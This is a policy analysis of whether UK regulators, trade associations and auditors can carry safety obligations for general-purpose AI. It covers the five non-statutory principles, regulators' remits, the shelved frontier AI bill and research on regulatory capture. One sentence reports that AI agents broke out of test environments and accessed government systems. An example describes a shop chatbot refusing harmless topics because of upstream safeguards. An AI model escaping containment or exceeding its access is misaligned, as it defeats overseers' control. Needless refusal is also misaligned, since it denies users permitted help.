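# Whether intermediary bodies can carry safety obligations for general-purpose AI across sectors

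## What regulatory intermediaries are, and why general-purpose AI tests them

A regulatory intermediary is a body that stands between a rule-maker and those who must follow the rule, and interprets, applies or checks it. Examples include accountants who audit companies' books and private inspectors who visit food factories on a government's behalf. Governments have long used such bodies, mostly because they cannot employ enough people, or the right people, to explain and enforce every rule themselves. Some governments now want intermediaries to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). The UK has gone a long way in this direction. It has published five AI principles that have no legal force of their own, and it expects existing regulators, supported by trade associations and auditors, to turn them into binding requirements.

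The UK government uses "AI safety" to mean preventing and mitigating harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Rough adds that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. So the intermediaries have to apply principles whose purpose is in dispute, and apply them to models that a few companies build and every sector uses.

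### Regulator, intermediary, target

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, model regulation as a relation among three parties. A regulator (R) makes the rule, a target (T) has to follow it, and an intermediary (I) works between them, so that R → T becomes R → I → T. They define an intermediary broadly, as anyone who acts "directly or indirectly in conjunction with a regulator" to affect what the target does, a phrase that Hadfield and Clark (2026) quote in *Regulatory Markets* when they apply the model to AI. Commercial auditing firms, charities that write fair trade standards and government agencies all qualify. The regulator does not have to be a state. The American Academy of Political and Social Science (2017), which published the work, presents the model as describing all forms of regulation, with cases including food safety, credit ratings and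 medical devices.

Abbott and colleagues credit intermediaries with supplying expertise and feedback, helping to put rules into practice, monitoring targets, and building trust among people who cannot check for themselves. Putting a rule into practice involves interpretation, which can turn a vague rule into one that a firm can clearly break. Hadfield and Clark describe an example from China. A 2023 regulation required providers of generative AI, among other things, to take "effective measures" against discrimination, a requirement too vague for anyone to be certain that a provider had failed it. The national standards administration then turned the regulation into specific tests. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

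Interpretation is not always a technical job, though. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for steam boilers, and no one needed to vote on whether riverboats should explode. Hadfield and Clark contrast this with the statistical measures of bias that engineers now write into AI standards. Which measure counts as fair is a question that courts and legislatures argue over, and an intermediary that picks one has made a political choice on the public's behalf. (Clark works at Anthropic, a developer that such standards would bind, but the point does not depend on who makes it.)

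Intermediaries also form chains. In an example from Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal's *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* (2017), the US Food and Drug Administration supplements its own inspectors with private auditors who monitor food imports, and it empowers other private bodies to accredit those auditors. The chain runs from agency to accreditor to auditor to food producer. This lets the agency monitor factories it could never visit, but it also puts two organisations between the official who wrote the rule and the factory, each with its own reasons for doing the work. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal return to such chains in a later paper, *Enriching the RIT framework*, where they stress that intermediaries pursue diverse goals and that it matters who selects them and how. An auditor whom the producer picks and pays may end up serving the producer, which is one of several forms of capture.

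### Where UK regulators, trade associations and auditors fit

A sector regulator is a public body with legal powers over one industry or one kind of harm. The Financial Conduct Authority oversees an industry, and the Information Commissioner's Office deals with the misuse of personal data wherever it occurs. Regulators sometimes use the term more narrowly. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom was a sectoral regulator while his fellow witnesses worked across the whole economy.

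Each of these bodies has two roles in the model at once. When the government publishes a principle and expects the Financial Conduct Authority to apply it to banks, the government is R, the authority is I and the bank is T. But the authority is also an R itself, with its own statute, rules and power to punish the bank. Its power over the bank comes entirely from this second role. A bank answers the authority's questions about a lending tool because financial services law requires it to, and it would still have to answer if the government had never published a principle.

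A principle can therefore bind firms only within some regulator's remit, meaning the firms, activities and harms the regulator has legal power over. A data protection witness told the committee that his office had the powers it needed "to the extent that those harms relate to the processing of personal data". Other harms fall to another regulator or to none. Remits also tend to cover only certain stages of a product's life. According to Computer Weekly, UK regulators told the same inquiry that their powers over AI cover only its use and deployment, and that none of Ofcom, the data protection office and the equality regulator can refuse a new AI product or approve it in advance.

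Trade associations and auditors are further down the chain. An association of insurers, for example, can write a code that specifies what a regulator's fairness requirement means for pricing policies. It has the expertise to do this, but its members are the firms the code would restrain. Auditors monitor companies by checking their claims or systems against a stated standard, so they depend on someone else to set one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to classify. It tests advanced models and has considerable expertise, but it is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that it relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee it access to a model before release.

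### The four parts of an obligation

The legal scholar Julia Black, whom Hadfield and Clark quote, defines regulation as "sustained and focused attempts to change the behavior of others", usually through rules or norms and a means of implementing and enforcing them. A safety obligation that fits this definition has four parts: a standard, a party who must meet it, a check on whether that party did, and a sanction if it did not.

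Airlines show how several bodies can share regulatory work. Aviation law sets the security standard and names the airline as the responsible party, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud*. The airline then checks passengers' identities and sanctions some of them on the spot by refusing to let them board. Banks play a similar role in preventing money laundering. In both industries, a company is both the target of a rule and the intermediary that applies it to customers.

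Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies, which rent out the computing power that AI requires, to act as regulatory intermediaries for AI developers. Cloud companies could impose a strong sanction, since a developer that loses its computing power cannot train a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at the time). They are less able to check compliance. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that a cloud company could probably tell training from ordinary use and measure how much computing a customer consumed, but could not confirm that the customer had run a particular safety test without access to the customer's code and data. Government would have to set the entire standard. Some of the largest cloud companies are also AI developers themselves or close partners of one.

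Each regulator, association or auditor in the UK's chain can be assessed in the same way, by asking which of the four parts it can supply. A non-statutory principle alone provides only a loosely worded standard, so the other three parts must come from elsewhere.

### How a general-purpose model reaches its users

*International AI safety report 2025* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes general-purpose AI as systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, translating or generating images. This generality makes them valuable, but it also means they can't be made safe in the usual way, by testing them for a known job as an engineer would test an engine. Hadfield and Clark observe that the developers of a large language model cannot anticipate every use of it, let alone test for them all, and that those who deploy it may know too little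 about its design to predict how it might go wrong.

Three kinds of organisation are usually involved in bringing a general-purpose AI model into use. The developer trains the model and decides on its built-in safeguards. A product maker adapts it for a particular purpose and sells the result. The deployer, such as a law firm or a hospital, uses the product in its own work. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two companies that fine-tune OpenAI's models, which means training them further, on their own legal data. The developer supplies the computing power for the fine-tuning and earns revenue from it, so the developer and the product maker make the product together.

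Real supply chains are more complicated than this. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation upstream of another if it provides something that materially enables the other's AI work, and call the recipient downstream. They used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations, and found a network with loops. OpenAI appears as a research lab, a supplier of models and the operator of its own chatbot. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business. The search began from 36 large model providers and used mainly English-language sources, so the map is most detailed around developers and presumably least detailed around the banks, hospitals and schools that sector regulators oversee.

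Each party's knowledge matters more here than the exact shape of the network. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this knowledge stage by stage, calling the product maker the "deployer" and the organisation at the end the "user". Developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how others will use the models. Product makers are often smaller and less technically able, yet they shape the model for the settings where harm occurs. The organisation at the end understands its own use best but may know nothing of the failures that others found earlier. Suppliers sometimes keep a risk to themselves for commercial reasons and sometimes have not noticed it. The most awkward risks belong to no single supplier because they arise only when two companies' components are used together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading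 Effects* (2026) similarly concludes, from a technical perspective, that each party can generally see and control only the component it manages.

### One model in a bank, a hospital and a school

A hypothetical case shows how this affects sector regulation. Suppose training has left a model with a flaw that makes it occasionally omit exceptions near the end of a long document when summarising it. Three companies build products on the model. A bank uses one to summarise loan applications, and refuses a loan because the summary left out that a debt had been repaid. A hospital uses another to summarise patients' records, and a doctor prescribes a drug without learning of the patient's allergy. A school uses the third to summarise files on pupils who need extra support, and withdraws help from a child whose file said it should continue.

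The financial regulator now has a complaint about lending, the health authorities have a prescribing error, and the schools inspectorate has a case of a neglected pupil. Each can investigate the institution it oversees, and each may reasonably conclude that a member of staff should have read the whole file. No one has reason to compare the three incidents, and the developer, who could recognise the pattern, may hear of none of them. Even a regulator that suspected the model could do little more than tell its own institutions to add a check or stop using the product. Only the developer can retrain the model, which can fix the problem in all three sectors.

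Suppose any one model has a 1 in 20 chance of carrying this flaw. If the three institutions relied on three unrelated models, the chance of all three having it at once would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. With a shared model, it is 1 in 20. The expected number of affected institutions is 0.15 either way, but with a shared model the faults occur together, in institutions that do not communicate with one another. Sharing a model also means that one good test before release would protect everybody, which is an advantage if someone has both the duty and the access to carry it out.

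Milder versions of the problem already occur. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) reports that AI supply chains have produced biased housing recommendations, and warns that the effects of one biased component could extend to finance and healthcare. It also gives the hypothetical example of a shop whose customer-service chatbot will not discuss cleaning products or BB guns, because the upstream developer built in refusals as a safety measure that makes no sense in a shop.

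### Govern the use or govern the making

People disagree about what follows from this. One camp thinks sector experts should govern the use of AI, and that the government's main task is to equip them, because context matters most. An omission that endangers a patient would only be a nuisance in a summary of a staff meeting, and a health regulator knows the difference where a general AI authority might not. This camp also argues that developers cannot foresee every use, so rules aimed at them would have to be either very vague or very restrictive. Laws about outcomes, in contrast, still apply when the technology changes, since a lender must treat customers fairly whatever software it uses.

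The other camp replies that some risks arise in the model itself, before any sector uses it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November 2026 that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. A model still being tested has no deployer, so no sector regulator obviously has jurisdiction over it. Fairness is another reason to place duties on developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and worse placed to spot a risk, and that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent the harm. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a more gradual approach, which would place duties on upstream developers before directly regulating the firms that modify their models, while still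 treating those firms as an essential part of the system.

Reed and colleagues think no single party should bear the whole burden, because that party would answer for things it neither knows about nor controls. They would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but keep the regulated firm at the end of the chain primarily responsible. Microsoft, which supplies AI to such firms, funded the work, so readers may want to consider this when weighing that last recommendation. The paper's account of who knows what is still persuasive, and it counts against any scheme that places duties only on deployers. In the invented case, the bank, the hospital and the school would notice the flaw late, if at all, and none of them could fix it.

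UK regulators can reach the bank, the hospital and the school more easily than the developer. Most advanced models come from companies headquartered in the United States and China, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach. The government has not decided what to do. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote to the committee's chair in September 2026 that the government was examining how existing institutions and regulation needed to respond, and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

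## How the UK turns non-statutory principles into requirements on firms

The UK's five principles come from a white paper, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published on 29 March 2023. (DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.) In summary, they are:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work safely and reliably throughout their lives, and those responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
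- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI, and regulators should have enough information to apply the other principles.
- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for the supply and use of a system.
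- **Contestability and redress.** People whom an AI decision harms should, where appropriate, be able to challenge it.

DSIT decided not to put the principles into law "initially". It argued that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to new technology, and that existing regulators knew their sectors best. It also rejected a single AI regulator, which it expected to conflict with the existing ones. Each existing regulator would apply the principles to the uses of AI within its remit and publish guidance on how firms could comply. DSIT wanted regulators to judge each use by its likely results.

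Publishing the principles changed little in law. DSIT endorsed the fifth, contestability and redress, but said its approach would not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system therefore had the same legal options after publication as before.

### Guidance that regulators could decline

In February 2024 the government replied to 409 written submissions on the white paper. The reply, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), kept the principles non-statutory. On the same day DSIT published advice for regulators, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), which calls the principles "voluntary" and leaves their use "ultimately at regulators' discretion".

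The advice on safety lists things a regulator "could" do, such as telling firms how much safety risk AI poses in its sector, giving them examples of risk assessments, or encouraging companies along the supply chain to test systems and share the results. DSIT mentioned technical standards that might help, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation manages AI, without endorsing any. It preferred regulators to promote understanding rather than set out step-by-step processes, and suggested products such as leaflets and webpages.

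Whether a principle affects a firm therefore depends on two choices by the regulator. It can decide that the principle is irrelevant to its work. If it decides the principle is relevant, it can still choose to publish nothing more than a leaflet. DSIT left these choices to regulators because many of them are independent of ministers, and some already had legal definitions of safety or fairness that a policy paper could not override.

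Ministers wrote to 14 public bodies, asking each to publish an update on its approach to AI by 30 April 2024. DSIT encouraged them to cover their steps in line with the white paper, the AI risks in their sectors, their skills and any skills gaps, and their plans for the next 12 months. The UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists updates from 13 regulators, among them the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The updates set out each regulator's thinking and intentions, and a firm cannot be in breach of them.

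### Where the legal force comes from

Before the white paper, some regulators had told DSIT that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles. This was a serious objection because Parliament creates most regulators by statute, and a regulator may do only what its statute allows.

In practice, a regulator that takes up a principle first looks for a duty in the law it enforces that covers the same subject. It then publishes guidance on what that duty means for firms that use AI. If a firm ignores the guidance, the regulator still has to prove a breach of the underlying duty, because such guidance is rarely binding by itself. A firm can usually depart from the guidance if it meets the duty in another way.

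Guidance cannot create such a duty where none exists. Road safety law relied on licensing human drivers, and DSIT acknowledged in the white paper that regulators alone could not adapt this system to self-driving cars. Parliament had to change the law, which it did through the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

This makes it hard to tell how much the principles have achieved. In 2024 DSIT cited the MHRA's programme on software and AI in medical devices as an example of regulators leading the way, but that programme began in 2021, two years before the white paper. A better example of the principles' possible influence is the Competition and Markets Authority's review of foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. It appeared in September 2023, after the white paper, though the authority could have carried it out under its existing powers. The clearest effects of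 the principles are a shared vocabulary and a reason for regulators to report publicly on AI.

### The safety principle in finance, medicine and data protection

DSIT expected safety to be a core concern for some regulators and a marginal one for others. This difference shows in how the FCA, the MHRA and the ICO treat the principle of "safety, security and robustness". Each published a paper in April 2024 relating the principles to its work, and each relies on older law for the four parts of an obligation.

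| | FCA | MHRA | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on the principles | *AI Update* | *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* | *Regulating AI: The ICO's strategic approach* |
| Source of legal force | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and rules made under it | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Data Protection Act 2018 |
| Standard | Adequate systems for managing risk | Software validated to the state of the art | Security that matches the risk to personal data |
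| Who must meet it | The financial firm | The manufacturer of the device | The organisation that decides how to use the data, and any company processing it on its behalf |
| Check | Supervision and demands for information | Independent assessment before sale for higher-risk devices, and incident reports afterwards | The organisation's own risk assessment, and ICO audits and investigations |
| Sanction | Fines and limits on the firm's business | Removal from the market and prosecution | Orders to change or stop, and fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

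The FCA's rules govern how a firm runs itself. In the earlier example, a bank's AI summary left out that an applicant had repaid a debt. The FCA would ask whether the bank had understood the risk of such errors, put someone in charge of it and checked the tool's output. It could also use the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Since March 2025, banks and insurers have also had to be able to keep disruption to their important services within set limits, including when a service depends on an outside supplier's model. None of these rules was written for AI, and in September 2025 the FCA announced that it did not plan to add AI-specific rules.

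The MHRA regulates the product. A manufacturer has to show that its software works for the stated medical purpose, and since June 2025 it has had to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. Of the three regimes, only this one can require an outside check before a product goes on sale. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its stated purpose, so a general-purpose model sold for writing and summarising usually doesn't count, even if the same company's software for diagnosing disease does. DSIT noted that the MHRA can require a manufacturer to withdraw an unsafe device, and that serious breaches can lead to criminal prosecution.

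For the ICO, safety mostly means the safety of personal data. An organisation must protect the data in proportion to the risk, and must assess the risk in advance if its plans are likely to endanger people's rights. A hospital whose AI tool leaked patients' records would probably be in breach. The bank's faulty summary could breach a separate rule that personal data must be accurate, though it would not be a security failure. If a chatbot gave a stranger instructions for making a poison, the ICO would have no obvious case, because that need not involve anyone's personal data. The ICO updated its *Guidance on AI and data protection* in March 2023 to say more about fairness, and published an AI and biometrics strategy in June 2025.

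One principle has become three obligations on different parties: a bank must be well organised, a medical device must work, and data must be secure. Each requirement suits its setting and is backed by penalties, so supporters of the UK's approach can reasonably call this a success. But each existed in substance before the principle did, and none places a general duty on a model's developer to make the model safe. A developer comes under these rules only when it does something they already cover, such as processing personal data or selling a medical device.

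### The duty to "have regard"

After a trial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", DSIT expected to place regulators under a legal duty to have due regard to the principles.

The duty would have bound regulators without changing firms' obligations. DSIT explained that a regulator would have to show that it had taken account of each principle, but could still conclude that its sector needed no action. Regulators who doubted that their statutes let them consider the principles would have gained a clear mandate to do so. Outsiders would have gained a ground for challenging regulators in court, because a court can overturn a public body's decision if the body ignored something the law told it to consider. The duty would not have given any regulator new powers to inspect models, demand documents or fine companies.

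DSIT reported that most people who answered the consultation question on the duty supported it. Nearly a quarter added that regulators would need more money and skills to carry it out. Around a third thought the framework needed further legal measures, with many suggesting wider powers for regulators. Others feared that a rushed duty would disrupt regulation and innovation, and wanted to see how the principles interacted with existing law first.

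DSIT sided with the cautious group for the time being. It wrote that a non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability" and that it would decide later, partly on the basis of updates that regulators were due to publish that April. The weakness of this plan was that much of the evidence on whether regulators needed a legal duty would come from the regulators themselves, since DSIT had let each one choose the form and substance of its update. The Conservatives lost the July 2024 general election before ministers reached a decision.

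Lord Harper, a Conservative peer and former minister, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that he opposed a single AI regulator but supported a relatively short law giving existing regulators the duty (Hansard, 2026).

### The letters of January 2026

Labour ministers kept the practice of writing to regulators but changed what they asked for. The template letter of 28 January 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026), asked each recipient to publish a plan by May. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Peter Kyle, then business secretary, suggested that plans include guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, approval processes for products that change after approval, work on making anonymised or synthetic data available, and sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

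Kendall and Kyle did not mention the five principles in the template. They opened with economic growth and asked regulators to report every year on how their approach had "enabled innovation and growth driven by AI". In 2024, ministers had asked for an analysis of the risks in each sector. The 2026 template has no equivalent request, although it describes public confidence in safety as a condition for adopting AI.

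The list of recipients also changed. DSIT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) lists 19 regulators, chosen from sectors where AI "has the most potential". The new recipients include the Civil Aviation Authority, the Care Quality Commission and the Environment Agency. Ofcom, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Office for Nuclear Regulation received the 2024 request but are not on the 2026 list. Their absence suggests that ministers did not choose recipients by the harm AI could do, since these three bodies regulate online safety, discrimination and nuclear power.

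The plans could still matter to firms, because the 2026 letters listed first the guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, which turns a vague duty into something a compliance officer can use. Replying for the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, Breeden and Woods (2026) told ministers on 1 April that safe AI innovation had been an area of focus for several years. The ICO (2026) responded on 29 May with its progress on the 2025 strategy and its plans for the next 12 months. However, the ministers' letters, like the principles, have no legal force over firms, and ministers asked regulators to report on growth more explicitly than on safety.

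### A frontier AI bill, promised and shelved

The UK government, which had introduced the principles, also made the most thorough official argument for going beyond them. In its 2024 response, DSIT still thought it right to regulate the use of AI for the large majority of systems, but it made an exception for highly capable general-purpose models. It argued that one flaw in such a model could cause harm across the whole economy, and that the model's many uses meant it did not "fit neatly within the remit of any one regulator". Developers of these models had the least clear legal responsibilities of any AI developers, although their systems posed some of the greatest potential risks.

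DSIT illustrated the problem with an invented accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd. The firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's model. The tool discriminates against a well-qualified applicant because the model was trained on biased employment data. Under equality law, the accountancy firm would normally be liable, and it would be difficult to hold anyone further up the chain liable. The party that could correct the fault therefore has little legal reason to do so.

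The remedy would have been binding duties on the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. DSIT suggested identifying these developers by the computing used to train their models and the models' scores on tests of risky abilities, with thresholds that would change as the technology advanced. The duties might have covered risk management, corporate governance and transparency about training data. In the meantime the government relied on promises from companies. Seven frontier companies had published safety policies before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and leading companies had pledged to give the new AI Safety Institute (now AISI) priority access to their systems.

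But DSIT set demanding conditions for any new law. Ministers would first have to find existing safeguards inadequate, doubt that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary promises, and conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. They would also need confidence that a law would reduce the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation or competition. DSIT promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024, but the election took place before it gave one.

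Labour promised in its manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models. The government repeated the commitment in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. In 2025 ministers postponed the measure in favour of a broader bill later. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, also contained no AI bill. It announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let firms test new products in sandboxes across the economy.

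Members of the House of Lords have tried to legislate without the government. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, introduced a private member's bill in November 2023 that would have created an AI authority and written principles like those in the white paper into law. It passed the Lords but fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and he reintroduced it in 2025. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, proposed a bill to turn AISI into an independent statutory body. He told the Lords in June 2026 that the bill had not been drawn in the ballot for debating time, and warned that a future government could close the institute overnight.

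Lord Holmes also opened that debate, where several peers asked why the government had dropped its promise. According to Hansard, Baroness Lloyd, the minister replying, said that AI was a general-purpose technology, so most systems should be regulated at the point of use by people who understood the sector. In 2024, DSIT had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about the most capable models, treating their generality as a reason for binding duties on developers. The two positions can be reconciled, since both concern "most" systems and Lloyd did not rule out an exception, but she did not offer one. When Lord Holmes asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator, she answered a different part of his question, saying that consistency was not always the most important aim.

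Other peers defended regulatory restraint. Lord Young of Acton argued that compliance costs would favour large incumbents over new companies. He also thought that Anthropic's decision to submit its Claude Mythos model to AISI for testing showed that companies had commercial reasons to take safety seriously. Anthropic had also chosen not to release the model to the public because of its dangerous capabilities, but Lord Watson, a Labour peer, saw no guarantee that a more profit-driven company would do the same.

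The government then changed again, although Labour stayed in power, and so did its departments. The Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the AI minister's speech of 12 October 2026, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. In the same month, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, described planned changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, which would be narrower than the bill Labour had promised.

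In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including no statutory right of access to models and no power to stop a dangerous one. Early in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a UK AI law, arguing that it could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Parliament had not passed binding duties on developers more than two and a half years after DSIT set out the case for them.

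### How common the arrangement is

Many other countries are in a similar position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies sell and use the models. It defines the frontier by the computing used in training, so France and Canada count as middle powers despite having well-known AI companies. The European Union is also one of the twenty.

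The team read laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, and recorded each relevant provision separately. They looked for assessment of systemic risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions with some means of detecting breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded when a jurisdiction had nothing on one of these. Their working paper describes the position at the end of July 2026.

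Schwab and colleagues found that much of the governance they mapped runs through sector-specific rules and existing institutions. Four in five of the bodies responsible for applying the provisions had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement generally has to wait for harm. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models. These figures count texts, so they give a minor reporting rule the same weight as a major prohibition, and they don't measure how well anyone enforces either.

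Australia has taken a similar approach to the UK. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, but it set them aside in its National AI Plan of December 2025. The plan relies on existing laws and leaves each regulator to deal with AI harms in its own field. Japan passed a general AI law in May 2025, but the law contains no penalties for companies. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, while enforcement depends on older laws and the ministries that administer them.

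Analysts disagree about whether these countries have chosen wisely or simply have few options. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues set out to test, argues that middle powers were never likely to constrain frontier developers through domestic law, that trying to do so is now counterproductive, and that they should concentrate on how AI is deployed. If he is right, the UK is putting its effort in the right place. Schwab and colleagues reply that countries can close some of their gaps alone, without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. They also found that almost no evaluation body in their sample had the power to act on what it discovered, which is directly relevant to the UK because it prefers testing to legislation.

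## How intermediaries weaken or strengthen the rules they pass on

Three UK regulators turned the safety principle into three different obligations. Some change is unavoidable when a general rule has to fit a particular firm. An intermediary can alter a rule by interpreting its wording, deciding how to check compliance, or advising the rule-maker on the next version. Researchers have documented intermediaries that weakened rules and others that improved them.

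### Routes of capture

Capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it should oversee. An intermediary gives those firms a second body to win over, one with its own interests. Abbott and colleagues trace capture and similar failures to the intermediary's character, goals and origins.

A regulated firm can capture the intermediary, most simply through money. A firm that pays its inspector and could hire another has leverage even if it never makes a threat. Where several certifiers compete, the firm needs to find only one that is lenient. Firms can also set up a friendly intermediary, such as a trade association, which interprets the rule leniently and recommends changes to the regulator. The regulator may treat these recommendations as expert advice, although it would have discounted them from a single firm. But an association may also put the industry's long-term reputation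 ahead of any one member's convenience.

The intermediary can also capture the regulator without any target being involved. Inspectors often know more than the regulator about what happens in practice, so a regulator that relies on their advice may end up following their lead. Inspection firms prefer checking documents to visiting sites, because it costs less and gives more consistent results, so they urge regulators to write rules that companies can satisfy with documents. *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* (Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019) describes a similar development in labour standards. Large audit firms began by providing checking services, gained a reputation as experts and went on to advise governments about forced labour, where they favoured voluntary rules and a larger role for business.

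Finally, the regulator can use the intermediary for its own ends. A government that is unwilling to act may appoint an intermediary to appear active or to distract from its own failings. Control by the regulator sometimes helps by keeping the intermediary to the purpose of the rule. But an auditor who cannot contradict the regulator provides little independent assurance, and firms that see the auditor as the regulator's agent may resist the whole scheme.

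Intermediaries can also protect against capture. A body independent of both the firm and the regulator can expose the firm's misconduct and the regulator's failure to deal with it. The firm would then have to win over two organisations that are watching each other.

### How an internal procedure becomes proof of compliance

A rule can also weaken without one party dominating another. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of how this happens, called legal endogeneity, in which companies help create the meaning of the laws that govern them. Her main example was US employment law after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do to prevent it.

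Employers responded with measures that outsiders could see, such as equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies against discrimination. These spread until most people regarded them as a normal part of a well-run company. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) cites research showing that plans increased the number of women and minority managers when they set concrete goals and someone held the employer accountable for meeting them, but that diversity training and several other popular measures achieved little. Many employers also gave their equal opportunity officers no real authority to change a decision.

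Lawyers nevertheless assured employers that such procedures would protect them, and made the same argument in court. Most federal judges had held senior positions in organisations and had represented large ones as lawyers, and they began to treat the existence of a procedure as a sign that the employer was fair. Each such ruling gave other employers a reason to adopt the procedure, whether or not it prevented discrimination. Personnel managers and employment lawyers had in effect become intermediaries, although no regulator had appointed them.

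### Measuring deference in 1,024 judgments

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this theory on federal court decisions. Krieger and colleagues later used the same data to test whether a judge's acceptance of a procedure was related to who won. The sample was roughly every fiftieth discrimination decision in a legal database, a total of 1,024 opinions from district and appeal courts between 1965 and 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and recorded how the judge had treated any of 45 types of workplace policy or practice.

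The team said that a judge "deferred" to a policy if the judge used it as evidence of fair treatment without properly examining whether it was adequate. Some judges never raised the question of adequacy. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeal court held a dismissed worker's failure to use the grievance procedure against him, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". Others called a policy adequate while describing facts that showed it was not. A few accepted that the policy was defective and relied on it anyway. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee alleged that her supervisor had harassed her, and the employer's policy required her to report harassment to that same supervisor. The court ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

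Deference became more common. District judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. The team found no deference in appeal court opinions before 1980, but found it in almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

Judges' deference to an employer's policy was also closely associated with defeat for the employee. Krieger and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. The coefficient for each policy that a judge deferred to was −1.10, which means the employee's odds of winning anything were about a third as high (e^−1.10 ≈ 0.33). An employee with a 50% chance of winning would instead have had a 25% chance. If the judge had examined the policy and found it adequate, the coefficient was −1.19 and the chance would have been about 23%. Employers therefore did almost as well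 when judges deferred to a policy without examining it as when judges examined and approved it.

The team could study only what judges wrote. A judge might have ruled for the employer on other grounds and cited the policy afterwards to justify the result. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the association was strongest among liberal judges, who were otherwise more sympathetic to employees. It also held in 450 opinions on employers' requests to end a claim of intentional discrimination before trial. Judges ruling on such requests may not legally draw inferences against the employee, so the policy would have been a poor justification for a decision made on other grounds.

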